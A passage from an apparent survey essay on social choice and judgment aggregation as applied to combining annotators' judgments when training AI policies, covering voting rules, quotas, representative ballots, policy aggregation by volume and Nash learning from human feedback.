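The same method gives the other entries in this table, which shows how often each vote reaches the right answer.

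| What is true | Share of requests | Premises, 3 annotators | Conclusion, 3 annotators | Premises, 101 annotators | Conclusion, 101 annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both premises | 25% | 52% | 38% | over 99% | 6% |
| Exactly one | 50% | 80% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Neither | 25% | 92% | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| All requests | 100% | 76% | 77% | over 99% | 76% |

With 101 annotators, a direct vote almost never leads to a refusal, even when the chatbot should refuse. List makes this point with the same 65% in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), and compares such a vote to a diagnostic test that gives nearly every patient the same result.

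With three annotators, the direct vote is slightly better. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that this happens when the group is small, the voters are not very competent and the premises are seldom true. The direct vote benefits from mistakes that cancel out. For example, if a request is illegal but an answer would be no help, an annotator who gets both premises wrong still correctly votes not to refuse. If the aim is to be right for the right reasons, voting on the premises is always better. Whenever a majority gets both premises right, each premise has a correct majority, but each premise can also have a correct majority when no majority gets both right.

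These percentages average over every way the votes could fall. A harder case is the one in which all three employees oppose a pay cut, although each of the three premises in its favour passes by two votes to one. Under the same assumptions, a two-to-one vote makes a premise 65% likely to be true, so the probability that all three are true is 0.65³, or 27%, and the employees are probably right to oppose the cut. With thirty employees divided in the same proportions, each premise would pass by ten votes, and the probability that all three were true would exceed 99%. By this calculation, the pay cut would probably be justified even though all thirty employees opposed it.

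I would not expect to see that happen, however, if the assumptions were true.

If all three premises were true, each person would have a 27% chance of accepting them all, and the chance that none of the thirty accepted all three would be about 1 in 15,000. A developer who saw thirty people divide like this should suspect that the assumptions are wrong, perhaps because the employees know of a reason against the sacrifice that isn't among the premises.

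List also describes cases in which voting on the parts hides a fault. The board of a space agency has to decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. Each expert is likely to notice if something is wrong but unlikely to identify the faulty component. If ninety experts all think the shuttle is unsafe but split evenly over which of three components is faulty, every component passes by sixty votes to thirty and the board approves the launch. List advises voting on whichever questions people are more likely than not to get right.

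The shuttle may be the closer parallel to a composite policy. People can often tell that a long conversation went badly without agreeing on where, and a developer who asked them about each reply separately might approve every one. When annotators judge the whole better than its parts, their unanimous rejection of the whole is strong evidence of a fault.

### Whether a group can hold a position that no member holds

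*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) defends groups that override their members, sometimes all of them. The argument concerns groups with a purpose, such as political parties and trade unions, whose earlier judgments limit what they can consistently decide later. Suppose a party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September a majority may want to spend more on everything else, even if every member's own views are consistent. A party that adopted all three positions would be ridiculed. To be effective and credible, it has to let its earlier judgments settle some of the later ones, whatever its members now think.

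Pettit concludes that such a group is an agent in its own right, with beliefs and intentions that can differ from those of every member. If the employees vote on the premises and stand by the result, their group intends to make the pay sacrifice although none of them wants to. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes this conclusion. It reports a test based on court precedents that found no such gap between a group's attitudes and its members', and it argues that the dilemma is about how to design institutions.

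Even if Pettit is right about parties and unions, the argument doesn't easily extend to annotators. Pettit contrasts groups that reason together with mere aggregates of people, and crowdworkers who label replies separately look like an aggregate. They have no joint record of commitments to live up to. The company that employs them may be a group agent, but then the position is the company's, not theirs. The argument applies better to a panel that meets, debates and votes.

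Consistency also doesn't require a group to override a unanimous view. The employees can't keep all their majority judgments, but they could give up one of the premises and keep their pay. Pettit allows groups to do this occasionally but not habitually. Doing it when every member rejects the conclusion seems as justified as doing it in any other case.

One commenter on the forum post objects to binding people in this way at all, arguing that if the conclusion is what matters, the group should vote on it. Otherwise, the commenter says, people have to live with an inference that none of them made. Deliberating first doesn't settle which to vote on, because, as Pettit points out in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, people can debate the premises and then vote on either the premises or the conclusion.

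The objection has two replies. Coyne mentions the common view that outvoted people have reason to accept majority decisions, particularly when they vote on many issues and can expect to win on some. But this defends each decision separately, and nobody voted on the combination. Bovens and Rabinowicz describe another of Pettit's arguments, that voting on premises puts the reasons for a decision on the public record, where citizens can challenge them. This helps contributors to an AI system only if they can see those reasons and have a way to get the policy changed.

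### In defence of compromise

A policy can be nobody's favourite and still be acceptable to everyone, like the repair that A, B and C all ranked second. People can also agree on a policy for different reasons. In List's example, every legislator wants to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious and one for economic. A majority rejects each reason, so a vote on the reasons would leave the habitat unprotected. Announcing an official reason could also lose support, because an atheist who would vote to protect the habitat may object to a declaration that it is God's creation.

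People may therefore endorse a chatbot's behaviour while disagreeing about the principles behind it. A developer who asks contributors to approve a written constitution could find less support than one who shows them how the model behaves.

List contrasts this view with a more demanding one, on which a group should be able to give coherent public reasons for its decisions. That demand applies more strongly to a chatbot than to a law about one park, because a chatbot has to handle cases that nobody discussed and users ask it to explain itself. If it treats similar complaints differently because different annotators supplied the examples, it may have no good explanation, even if each reply was a reasonable compromise.

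A compromise that everyone rejects isn't always a mistake, either. Dana and Eli both rejected a compromise worth 6 to each of them because they wanted at least 7. But both would prefer it to a coin toss between their favourite policies. Each of those policies is worth 10 to one of them and nothing to the other, so the toss would give each only 5 on average. They rejected the compromise because they want incompatible things, and the company had nothing better to offer them both.

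### Which failures count as faults

The four grades of missing endorsement therefore matter to different degrees, depending on the annotators' role.

| The policy is | If annotators extend the designers' judgment | If they give evidence about facts | If they have authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contributor's first choice | no fault | no fault | no fault |
| Unacceptable to every contributor | a warning that the designers may reject it too | evidence against it | a fault if a more acceptable policy was available |
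| Worse than the same alternative for every contributor | a warning | evidence for the alternative | a fault, with few exceptions |
| In breach of a constraint that every contributor respects | a fault if the designers share the constraint | a fault unless the constraint is mistaken | a fault, with few exceptions |

The last two rows are the hardest to defend, but a defence is possible because a constraint that everyone respects can be mistaken. A, B and C might all think granting every remedy is excessive, while sales records show that customers treated this generously come back and spend more. The agent would then be right to grant them all, but only by luck, because the votes on the separate remedies provide no evidence about the combination.

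Inconsistency is easier to justify in a large set of factual labels. If each of 100 majority labels has an independent 99% chance of being right, it is reasonable to accept every one of them. But the chance that they are all right is only about 37%, so it is also reasonable to believe that at least one is wrong. A developer can sensibly hold these beliefs even though they can't all be true. This is harder to justify when a single action depends on several labels that contradict one another.

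If the annotators have authority, a constraint they all accept is about the clearest instruction they could give. The company could justify breaking it only by arguing that the annotators had exceeded their authority, which Coyne agrees can have limits. For example, they might all have agreed that the chatbot should refuse to help some unpopular group.

A policy that everyone would exchange for the same alternative is easiest to defend when people agree on that alternative only because their beliefs conflict. The two gentlemen both want a duel because each expects to win it. Both men would consider a policy that prevents the duel worse, but most people would still support that policy. One test is whether everyone would still prefer the alternative after sharing what they know. The annotators who are each outvoted on the prompt they care about most would still prefer it, because they have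 no factual disagreement to resolve.

The remaining defence is that a policy every annotator considers worse may be better for many people who weren't asked. Customers, for example, would presumably be delighted to receive all three remedies. This works only if the annotators don't already represent the people affected. Relying on this defence also makes the decision the company's own. Coyne warns against "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents a policy as its annotators' decision while keeping control of it, and a company that overrides all its annotators can't fairly say that they chose the result.

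## Remedies that change how judgments are combined

A company that doesn't want to override its annotators can combine their judgments in a different way. When the questions are closely linked, the impossibility theorems rule out any method that meets all their conditions, so each remedy must drop at least one.

### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

In the contract case, *premise-based voting* takes the majority's answers on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, then applies the law to them, which makes the defendant liable. *Conclusion-based voting* uses only the majority's verdict, which is that the defendant is not liable.

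Premise-based voting gives up independence, because the court's answer on liability no longer depends only on what the judges think about liability. In return, the court answers every question and never contradicts the law, as long as the premises have no logical links among themselves. The running example doesn't meet that condition. None of the remedies follows from the others, and if the company treated all three as premises, it would again be voting on each one separately. Even where the method works, it guarantees only that the result respects the shared rule. The employees who voted on premises reached a consistent decision to take a pay cut that all of them opposed.

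Conclusion-based voting gives up completeness. The court has a verdict that most judges support, but no position on whether there was a contract. A developer who used it would know that most annotators want the chatbot to answer a certain request, but not whether this is because they think the request is legal or because they think the answer would be no real help. Those reasons could lead to different replies to the next request.

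Premise-based voting can also reward false reports. Suppose Judge 2, who believes there was a contract but no breach, cares only about the verdict. If Judge 2 votes honestly, the court finds the defendant liable, which Judge 2 thinks is wrong. If Judge 2 claims that there was no contract, only Judge 1 still accepts the contract, and the court finds the defendant not liable. Dietrich and List proved in 2007 that premise-based voting is safe from such reports only if people are "reason-oriented", meaning they care about the group's answers on the premises. If everyone cares only about the outcome, strategic voting on the premises leads to the same verdict as a vote on the conclusion.

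Crowdworkers presumably have little reason to misreport their judgments, since they seldom know how others voted or what the developer will do with the labels. People who vote on a chatbot's constitution have more at stake. False reports can also cause harm when the labels are reused. If annotators mark illegal requests as legal to prevent refusals, a developer who later uses the "illegal" labels to train a filter will get a bad filter.

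### Deciding in sequence

The company could instead decide on the remedies one at a time and let earlier results limit later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such methods sequential priority rules. Premise-based voting is an example in which the premises come first. With the ballots of A, B and C, the first two remedies each pass by two votes to one, and the ban on granting all three then rules out the third.

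| Remedy decided last | The agent grants | Matching ballot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Store credit | refund and replacement | A |
| Replacement | refund and store credit | B |
| Refund | replacement and store credit | C |

This gives up independence too. All three remedies have the same support, so whoever sets the order chooses the result.

Deciding on remedies in a bad order can do more harm when support is uneven. Suppose 100 annotators each want exactly two of the three remedies: 49 leave out the refund, 49 leave out the replacement, and two leave out the store credit. The refund and the replacement then have 51 votes each, and the store credit has 98. If the company decides on the store credit last, the agent refuses it despite its 98 votes and grants the refund and the replacement, a package that only two annotators chose.

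One repair is to start with the judgments that have the largest majorities. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) includes one such rule, the ranked agenda rule. It would grant the store credit first and then one of the other two remedies, a package that 49 annotators chose. It can't help with A, B and C, because their majorities are all the same size.

The company could also hold live votes instead of using the ballots it already had, announcing each result before the next vote. Once the refund and the replacement had passed, A, B and C would all vote against store credit, so nobody would have to write the constraint down. This makes live voting attractive when a developer suspects that the questions are linked but doesn't know how.

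However, people who can predict the later votes may change their earlier ones. Xia and colleagues assume that all voters vote strategically and know one another's preferences and the order of the questions. They prove that with ten yes-or-no questions and at least 201 voters, the winner can be a combination that every voter ranks among the bottom seven of 1,024. In their construction, all voters prefer the same 969 other combinations to the winner. For some sets of preferences, the winner is near the bottom of every voter's ranking regardless of the order of the questions.

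Xia and colleagues chose these preferences to make the outcome as bad as possible, and strangers who label data online can't predict one another's votes. The finding is more relevant to a standing panel whose members know one another well.

### Requiring more than a majority

For the rule "not all three", any threshold above two-thirds prevents a contradiction. More generally, if k answers can't all hold together, requiring each to have the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the annotators prevents them from all being adopted. If all k met that threshold, fewer than 1/k of the annotators would reject each answer, so at least one annotator would reject none of them. That annotator would accept all k answers, which no consistent annotator does. Support must exceed 80% for five answers and 90% for ten.

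The company also has to decide what happens when neither "yes" nor "no" reaches the threshold. If "no" is the default, the rule violates systematicity, because a "yes" needs more votes than a "no". If both answers need the same large majority, the rule is incomplete and leaves some questions open. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) reports that a rule uses one threshold for all statements exactly when it satisfies anonymity and systematicity and never counts extra support against a statement. Majority voting is the only such rule that always accepts exactly one of a statement and its negation.

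On the ballots of A, B and C, no answer has more than two-thirds support, so none meets the quota. With "no" as the default, the agent grants nothing, which obeys the constraint but departs from each ballot on two remedies. Granting the refund and the replacement would match A's ballot and depart from B's and C's on two remedies each, so it is better for A and no worse for the others. If the annotators judge a package by counting departures from their ballots, the quota has produced a Pareto-dominated policy. If the company instead leaves the three questions open, the agent must still respond when a customer complains, and its response will probably depend on how the original model tended to behave.

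An advantage of quotas with "no" as the default is that annotators gain nothing by reporting false judgments, because these quotas keep independence and never count extra support against an answer.

The constitution project of Huang and colleagues used something like a quota. It required the product of two groups' rates of agreement with a statement to be at least 0.723, so if both groups agreed at the same rate, that rate was at least about 85%. Any six statements with that much support have at least one supporter in common, because at most 15% of voters rejected each statement and so at most 90% rejected one or more of the six. If the two groups agreed at different rates, the six statements still have a common supporter in at least one group. A contradiction among the chosen statements would therefore need at least seven of them, assuming that the voters were consistent and the estimates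 accurate. This protection was a side effect, since the team set the cut-off to get enough distinct ideas.

### Minimising total disagreement

Another approach is to choose the package that has the fewest total disagreements with the ballots, among those the constraint permits. Each remedy on which a package differs from someone's ballot counts as one disagreement.

| The agent grants | Disagreements with A | With B | With C | Total |
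| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three (forbidden) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Refund and replacement | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Refund and store credit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Replacement and store credit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Refund only | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The annotators' own ballots tie for the lowest permitted total. Granting only the replacement or only the store credit also gives a total of 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same pattern in the court example, where each judge's ballot has four disagreements and the combination that breaks the law has three.

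The company has to break the tie between whole packages, because tossing a separate coin for each remedy could grant all three. With more annotators, exact ties are less likely. Endriss and Grandi's *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter* gives an example in which 41 voters may accept at most two of three proposals. Applied to the remedies, 11 vote like A, 10 like B and 20 like C. C's package wins with 42 disagreements, one more than the forbidden package of all three remedies.

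This method gives up independence, since the answer on one remedy depends on the votes on the others. It satisfies every constraint the company writes down, and it agrees with majority voting whenever the majority's answers are consistent. It offers some protection against Pareto-dominated results, because if another permitted package were closer to one ballot and no further from the rest, its total distance would be lower and the method would have chosen it. But this protects only people who care equally about every answer, not annotators who each lose on the question they care about most.

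The combination with the fewest disagreements may still be nobody's first choice. In the 13-voter example of Brams and colleagues, which has no constraint, nobody voted for that combination.

A variant minimises the largest disagreement with any one person instead of the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three friends planning a birthday present. Two want to buy a book and a dinner, and the third wants to buy neither. Minimising the total disagreement means buying both, while minimising the largest means buying only one, which spreads the dissatisfaction evenly but is a plan none of them proposed.

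#### Which disagreements to count

Counting disagreements becomes less reliable when one answer follows from others. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about liability because they disagree about the breach, but the count includes both disagreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duddy and Piggins proposed in 2012 to count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set of judgments into another.

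This changes the result in court. Judge 2 can reach Judge 1's position in one step, by accepting the breach and with it liability, and Judge 3 can do so in one step by accepting the contract. Judges 2 and 3 are two steps apart. Judge 1's ballot is now a total of 2 steps from the other two, against 3 for each of the others, so the tie disappears and the defendant is liable. An annotation form can have the same problem. If three columns ask about harm in slightly different words, the simple count gives harm three times the weight of a criterion with one column.

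Judges can gain from false reports here too. Under the simple count, the court has a three-way tie, and one of the tied ballots makes the defendant liable. If Judge 2 falsely denies the contract, Judge 3's ballot wins outright with three disagreements, and the defendant goes free. The same lie works under premise-based voting.

The method can also be slow, though this probably matters little for a short guideline. Three remedies allow only eight packages, but 30 linked questions allow more than a billion combinations of answers, and no known method is fast in every case. Slavkovik points out that researchers have found practical ways to handle many other problems in logic that take just as much computation.

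### Choosing one contributor's ballot

Endriss and Grandi propose choosing only from the ballots people submitted. Their *average-voter rule* picks the ballot with the fewest total disagreements with the others. Their *majority-voter rule* picks the ballot closest to the result of separate majority votes. For A, B and C, both rules give the same three-way tie as before. With the 41 voters, the average-voter rule chooses C's package. The majority-voter rule still gives a three-way tie, because separate votes would grant all three remedies and each ballot differs from that result on exactly one.

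These rules are very different from always copying one fixed person, because every annotator has the same influence on which ballot wins. They give up independence, but the result satisfies any constraint that all the annotators' ballots satisfy, even an unwritten one, because the result is itself one of those ballots. Endriss and Grandi note that only rules that always return a submitted ballot have this property, because a result that nobody submitted would violate the constraint excluding only that result, which every submitted ballot satisfies.

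If each annotator's ballot is their favourite policy, this is the only remedy so far that rules out all four kinds of missing endorsement, because the result is always some annotator's first choice. But all the other annotators may dislike it.

The majority-voter rule can choose a very unpopular ballot. In an example from Endriss and Grandi, 23 voters decide on five proposals. Ten want only the second and third, ten want only the fourth and fifth, two want only the first, and one wants all except the first. Every proposal fails to win a majority. The ballot closest to rejecting everything is the one for the first proposal alone, so it wins, although 21 of the 23 voters opposed that proposal. Counted over all voters and proposals, it has 65 disagreements with the voters' choices. The average-voter rule chooses one of the two large groups' ballots, which has 48 disagreements. Rejecting everything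 would have 46, but no voter cast that ballot.

Endriss and Grandi prove that both rules always choose a ballot with less than twice the lowest possible number of disagreements, unless that number is zero. Both rules are also fast to compute because they only require comparing the submitted ballots. The average-voter rule has another advantage for a developer who hires annotators in batches. If two batches contain the same set of distinct ballots and the rule chooses the same ballot for each, it also chooses that ballot for the combined batch, whereas the majority-voter rule may choose a different one.

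*Representative-Voter Rules* (Endriss, 2014) adds the *plurality-voter rule*, which picks the most common ballot. For the three California bonds, the average-voter rule would select the same combination as the separate votes, with 5.9% support, because that combination was on some people's ballots. The plurality-voter rule would select "yes" to all three bonds, which had 25.8% support.

On a long ballot, however, the most common set of answers may come from voters who put in little effort, like those who voted "no" on all 28 California propositions.

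Choosing a whole ballot also gives up the benefits of combining people's contributions. A laundry robot that followed this principle would copy one complete demonstration and so fold either the sleeves or the bottom badly. And if the company chose a representative ballot separately for each type of complaint, it might choose a different annotator's ballot each time. The policy would then be composite again, and there might be no annotator who endorsed all of it.

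### When the annotators fit on a line

The company may not need a new rule if its annotators disagree in a simple enough way. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting produces consistent judgments under *unidimensional alignment*, which means that people can be ordered in a line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. This approach gives up universal domain, because the result covers only some combinations of ballots.

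Suppose five annotators stand in order of generosity, and store credit is the cheapest remedy.

| Remedy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refund | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Replacement | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Store credit | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

The majority's answers are the same as those of annotator 3, who stands in the middle. If annotator 3 supports a remedy, everyone on at least one side must support it too, and together they form a majority. The majority's answers are therefore consistent, and at least one annotator endorses them all.

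With an even number of annotators, two of them share the middle position. The group accepts whatever both accept, and it leaves a question open only if the vote is tied. List notes that the company can settle ties consistently by always siding with the same one of the two.

The annotators only have to differ along a single scale, such as from strict to lenient, and the line between "yes" and "no" can fall at a different point on that scale for each question. A developer can't create this alignment by choosing a voting rule, though discussion might help if it leads people to agree on what their disagreement is about. A careless label can break the alignment, but the majority may still be consistent, because alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary.

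List extends the result to questions that fall into separate groups with no logical links between them. For example, the annotators might line up by generosity on remedies and by formality on tone. Majority voting is still consistent overall, but the annotator in the middle may differ between groups, so there is no guarantee that any annotator agrees with the whole policy. The policy could follow annotator 3 on remedies and annotator 5 on tone, and neither of them might endorse the combination.

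### What a project would have to collect

Several of the rules need only the number of votes for each answer, so different people can judge different questions if each group is large and representative. Choosing a representative ballot, by contrast, requires the same people to answer every question.

| Rule | Data to collect | What the result is sure to have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premise-based voting | Votes on each premise and a shared rule that links them to the conclusion | Respect for that rule |
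| Conclusion-based voting | Votes on the conclusion | Majority support for that one answer |
| Deciding in sequence, from existing votes | Votes on each question, an order and written constraints | Respect for the written constraints |
| Quota | Votes on each question | Respect for shared constraints, if the threshold is high enough |
| Least total disagreement | Votes on each question and written constraints | Respect for the written constraints, and no better alternative for people who only count mismatches |
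| Representative ballot | Complete ballots | At least one person's full agreement, and respect for all shared constraints |
| Majority voting on a line, with an odd number of people | Complete ballots, to check the alignment | The same as a representative ballot |

None of these rules uses information about what people would accept. Most can't guarantee that even one annotator finds the whole policy acceptable, and none can guarantee that more than one does.

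Complete ballots are realistic for a short guideline or a few linked criteria, but not for a list as long as Huang and colleagues', and they are impossible to collect for every prompt a chatbot may receive. A developer could still use them for the questions whose answers are most likely to conflict, and take majority votes on the rest.

There seems to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer deliberately using one of these remedies to train a language model. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues discusses Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries, which combine preferences between replies rather than judgments on linked questions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reviews alignment under five themes, including pluralism, manipulation and participatory governance, but none is about linked judgments.

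The nearest recent use combines the answers of already-trained models. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina (2026) had language models rank values in ethnographic research, then merged the rankings of three models at a time using several methods, including Kemeny–Young, which minimises total disagreement between rankings. All the methods beat the average single model by 8 to 10 points on two measures of accuracy, but majority voting and Borda did slightly better than Kemeny–Young. This is weak evidence about annotators, because the task was to match experts' rankings and nobody was subject to the result.

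## Remedies that choose among whole policies

The remedies so far combine answers to a list of questions. A company can instead treat each complete policy as one candidate and assess how good it is for every contributor, judging the combination as well as the parts. But even a short list of questions allows too many policies for anyone to rank by hand.

### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use geometry to solve this problem. They assume that each contributor has an additive, Markovian reward that the company knows. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. These lists of frequencies fill a many-sided solid, the *state-action occupancy polytope*. A contributor's total reward from a policy is the sum of its frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A flat cut through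 the solid therefore separates the policies a contributor likes less than a given policy from those they like more. The policy's *rank* for that contributor is the share of the volume on the worse side, so a rank of 70% means that the contributor prefers it to 70% of all policies.

Ranks don't depend on the units of the rewards, which is useful because those units can't be inferred from people's behaviour. If the company doubles one contributor's rewards, the policy with the highest sum may change, but every contributor's ranks stay the same.

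Voting rules designed for a short list of candidates can then work on the whole solid.

| Rule | Policy it picks | Rank each contributor is sure of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | The favourite of the most contributors | None |
| Approval at 90% | The one that the most contributors rank at 90% or higher | None |
| Borda count | The one with the highest average rank | None |
| Proportional veto core | One that no group can veto | About 1/n, for n contributors |
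| Max-quantile | The one whose lowest rank is highest | At least 36.8% |

In the *proportional veto core*, a group containing x% of the contributors can veto x% of the policies. A group of 60% blocks a policy if all its members prefer the same 40% of the alternatives (or very slightly more) to that policy. To find a policy that survives, each of the n contributors in turn removes the remaining policies they like least, up to just under 1/n of the total volume. With the short list of remedies in the earlier ranking example, A removes store credit, B the replacement and C the refund, which leaves the repair.

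The max-quantile rule comes from *quantile fairness*. A policy is q-quantile fair if every contributor gives it a rank of at least q. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves a q of 1/e, or about 36.8%, however many contributors there are. The policy at the solid's centre of gravity achieves this because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side.

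No figure higher than 36.8% is possible in general, although the paper's example doesn't show this. The example has one state and many actions, and each contributor wants a different action, so every contributor ranks an even mixture of the actions at about 63%. The 36.8% limit appears if each contributor wants to *avoid* a different action.

The centre of gravity also shows which rules can pick a policy that every contributor ranks low. If a policy is in every contributor's bottom 36.8%, they all prefer the central policy, which each of them ranks at 36.8% or higher, so the first policy is Pareto-dominated. When a rule allows several policies, Alamdari and colleagues choose an undominated one, so none of their five rules can pick a policy that everybody ranks this low. Maximising a sum of rewards with positive weights can't pick one either. The rules differ in how they protect individuals.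 With a thousand contributors, the veto core guarantees each of them only that the policy is not in their bottom 0.1%.

These methods depend on the rewards including what people care about. A, B and C rank the generous agent at zero if the rewards include the penalty for granting all three remedies, but the agent may win if they omit it.

### What the ranks cost and what they mean

Some of these rules are hard to compute. Alamdari and colleagues prove that approval voting is NP-hard when the threshold is above 7/8, and that no efficient algorithm can come close to the plurality winner in every case unless P = NP. They do not determine how hard the Borda count is to compute. The veto core and the max-quantile rule are easier because a computer can estimate volumes by random sampling.

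Their experiments simulated an inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. Contributors cared about different warehouses, and the researchers deliberately gave the contributors' rewards different scales. The table reports the Gini index, which is zero when all contributors do equally well relative to their own best and worst outcomes.

| Rule | 5 contributors, one warehouse each | 10 contributors, random sets of warehouses |
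| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total reward | 0.439 | 0.202 |
| Best result for the worst-off | 0.286 | 0.213 |
| Approval at 90% | 0.079 | 0.126 |
| Borda count | 0.023 | 0.103 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.063 |

The rule that maximised total reward gave almost no weight to one contributor. Plurality produced a perfect result for one contributor but gave no weight to nearly all the others. The problem had only 243 states and six actions, and each rule took under ten minutes to run after up to two hours of sampling. Scaling beyond thousands of contributors, states and actions needs better algorithms, according to Alamdari and colleagues, and a chatbot has vastly more states than that.

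A contributor can also rank a policy highly without approving of it. Most ways of running a warehouse or answering a customer are terrible, so a contributor could rank a policy above 99% of the alternatives and still find it unacceptable.

Ranks also depend on how the company describes the actions. Suppose the agent can refund or refuse, and it refuses half the time. A contributor who wants refunds gives this policy a rank of 50%. If the company then lists "refund to card" and "refund by cheque" as separate actions, the same behaviour has a rank of 25%, even though neither the customer nor the contributor has changed. The rank falls because a smaller share of the possible mixtures now refuse more than half the time.

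### A lottery that no other policy beats

*Nash learning from human feedback* needs only comparisons between replies, whereas the method of Alamdari and colleagues needs everyone's reward function. It sets up a game in which two policies reply to the same prompt and a randomly chosen annotator picks the better reply. A policy's score is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and the goal of training is a policy that no other policy beats on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for one prompt with a fixed set of replies, the solution is a *maximal lottery*, which picks a reply at random, with a specific probability for each.

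If one reply beats every other in a majority vote, the lottery always picks it. In the cycle among the refund, the replacement and store credit, the lottery gives each reply a probability of one third. Any agent that favoured one of these replies would lose to an agent that favoured the reply that beats it.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested this on a small language model that had to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from imaginary voters. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, ordinary training with a reward model produced a model that always answered "green", while a form of Nash learning produced each colour about a third of the time. In another test, the preferences followed the same pattern as the earlier example, in which three of five annotators put a refund first but a repair had the higher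 Borda score. Blue replaced the refund, red the repair and green the replacement. Ordinary training chose red, and Nash learning chose blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, ordinary training switched to blue.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues count choosing blue as a success because a majority wants it. But two of the five voters rank blue last, and nobody ranks red last. A developer mainly worried that contributors will find the policy unacceptable might prefer red.

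The best argument for Nash learning concerns total welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's *distortion* as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that people may get only half of what they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number β measures how reliably people choose the reply they value more. With unlimited data, Nash learning has a distortion of

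(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 |

The guarantee gets worse as people become more reliable, because someone who always picks the better of two replies gives the same answer whether they care a little or a lot. Someone who hesitates reveals that the difference is small. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this formula in the worst case if each person supplies one comparison.

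When β is large, ordinary reward fitting has a distortion of at least about β, twice that of Nash learning. Developers also normally keep the policy close to the original model. With that restriction, the worst case for ordinary fitting grows exponentially with β, and it has no limit if the two replies in a comparison are not drawn independently. Nash learning's guarantee stays the same. These are worst cases, so they don't show that ordinary training usually does this badly. They also concern averages, which can be high even when some people get nothing.

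### Whether anyone endorses a lottery

In the cycle, each annotator gets their first, second and last choices equally often. They may well accept this as fair, as people accept a coin toss to settle a dispute. But a customer who is refused a refund for a broken kettle may think it unfair if another customer got one for the same problem.

A maximal lottery never uses a reply that everyone ranks below the same alternative, because replacing that reply would produce a lottery that beats the original. But this guarantee applies only to single replies, not to the lottery as a whole. Suppose A, B and C have the same cycle as before, but each now ranks a repair third of four.

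| | First choice | Second choice | Repair | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value to each annotator | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0 |

The refund, the replacement and the store credit each beat the repair by two votes to one, so Nash learning never offers the repair. An equal lottery over the other three options is worth (10 + 9 + 0) ÷ 3, or 6.33, to every annotator. A certain repair is worth 8, so every annotator would prefer it, and the lottery is Pareto-dominated. The comparisons don't record that each annotator finds the repair almost as good as their second choice and their last choice far worse. Borda scores don't pick the repair either.

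The timing of the draw also matters. Suppose the company chooses at random among the original ballots of A, B and C, each of which grants two remedies. If the agent draws one ballot at the start of a chat and follows it throughout, it always grants a package that somebody chose. If it draws separately for each remedy, it grants each with a probability of two-thirds, so it grants all three in 8 out of 27 chats (about 30%) and none in 1 out of 27.

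The same thing can happen when a company turns a point in Alamdari and colleagues' solid back into a policy, because the point records only frequencies. If the state shows only which remedy comes next, one draw per chat and three separate draws have the same frequencies, and the standard conversion produces the separate draws. If the state lists the remedies already granted, the conversion preserves the packages. A language model can likewise keep to one draw within a conversation, because its input includes what it has already written, but it normally makes a new draw in the next conversation.

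Nash learning also doesn't prevent the problem that arises across prompts. It averages its score over prompts, so a sufficiently flexible policy can win by treating each prompt as a separate game, which means following the majority on a yes-or-no prompt. In the earlier example, where each of the three annotators is outvoted on the prompt they care about most, Nash learning would therefore choose the policy that all three dislike.

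### Comparing complete trajectories

A company could avoid this by asking annotators to compare complete trajectories, or bundles of answers to several prompts. Each annotator could then weigh the loss on an important prompt against the gains on minor ones. The company might not be able to collect enough of these comparisons, as with ratings of whole chats.

Another objection, from Pitis, is that people who judge a trajectory often think about what might have happened instead, so their preferences may not obey the axioms that allow a reward function to represent them. For example, suppose an agent guesses a customer's address and happens to be right. The finished chat looks quick and pleasant, but an annotator might mark it down because the guess was reckless. Pitis would rather start from preferences over *prospects*, meaning everything that might follow if the agent adopts a certain plan.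 These preferences better describe what a contributor would endorse, but a prospect is harder to show someone than a transcript.

### Adding memory to the reward

For contributors who differ in patience, Pitis offers a repair that requires only one remembered number per contributor. The number starts at that contributor's weight. After each step, the agent multiplies it by the contributor's discount factor. (A common rescaling of all the weights makes no difference to the choice.)

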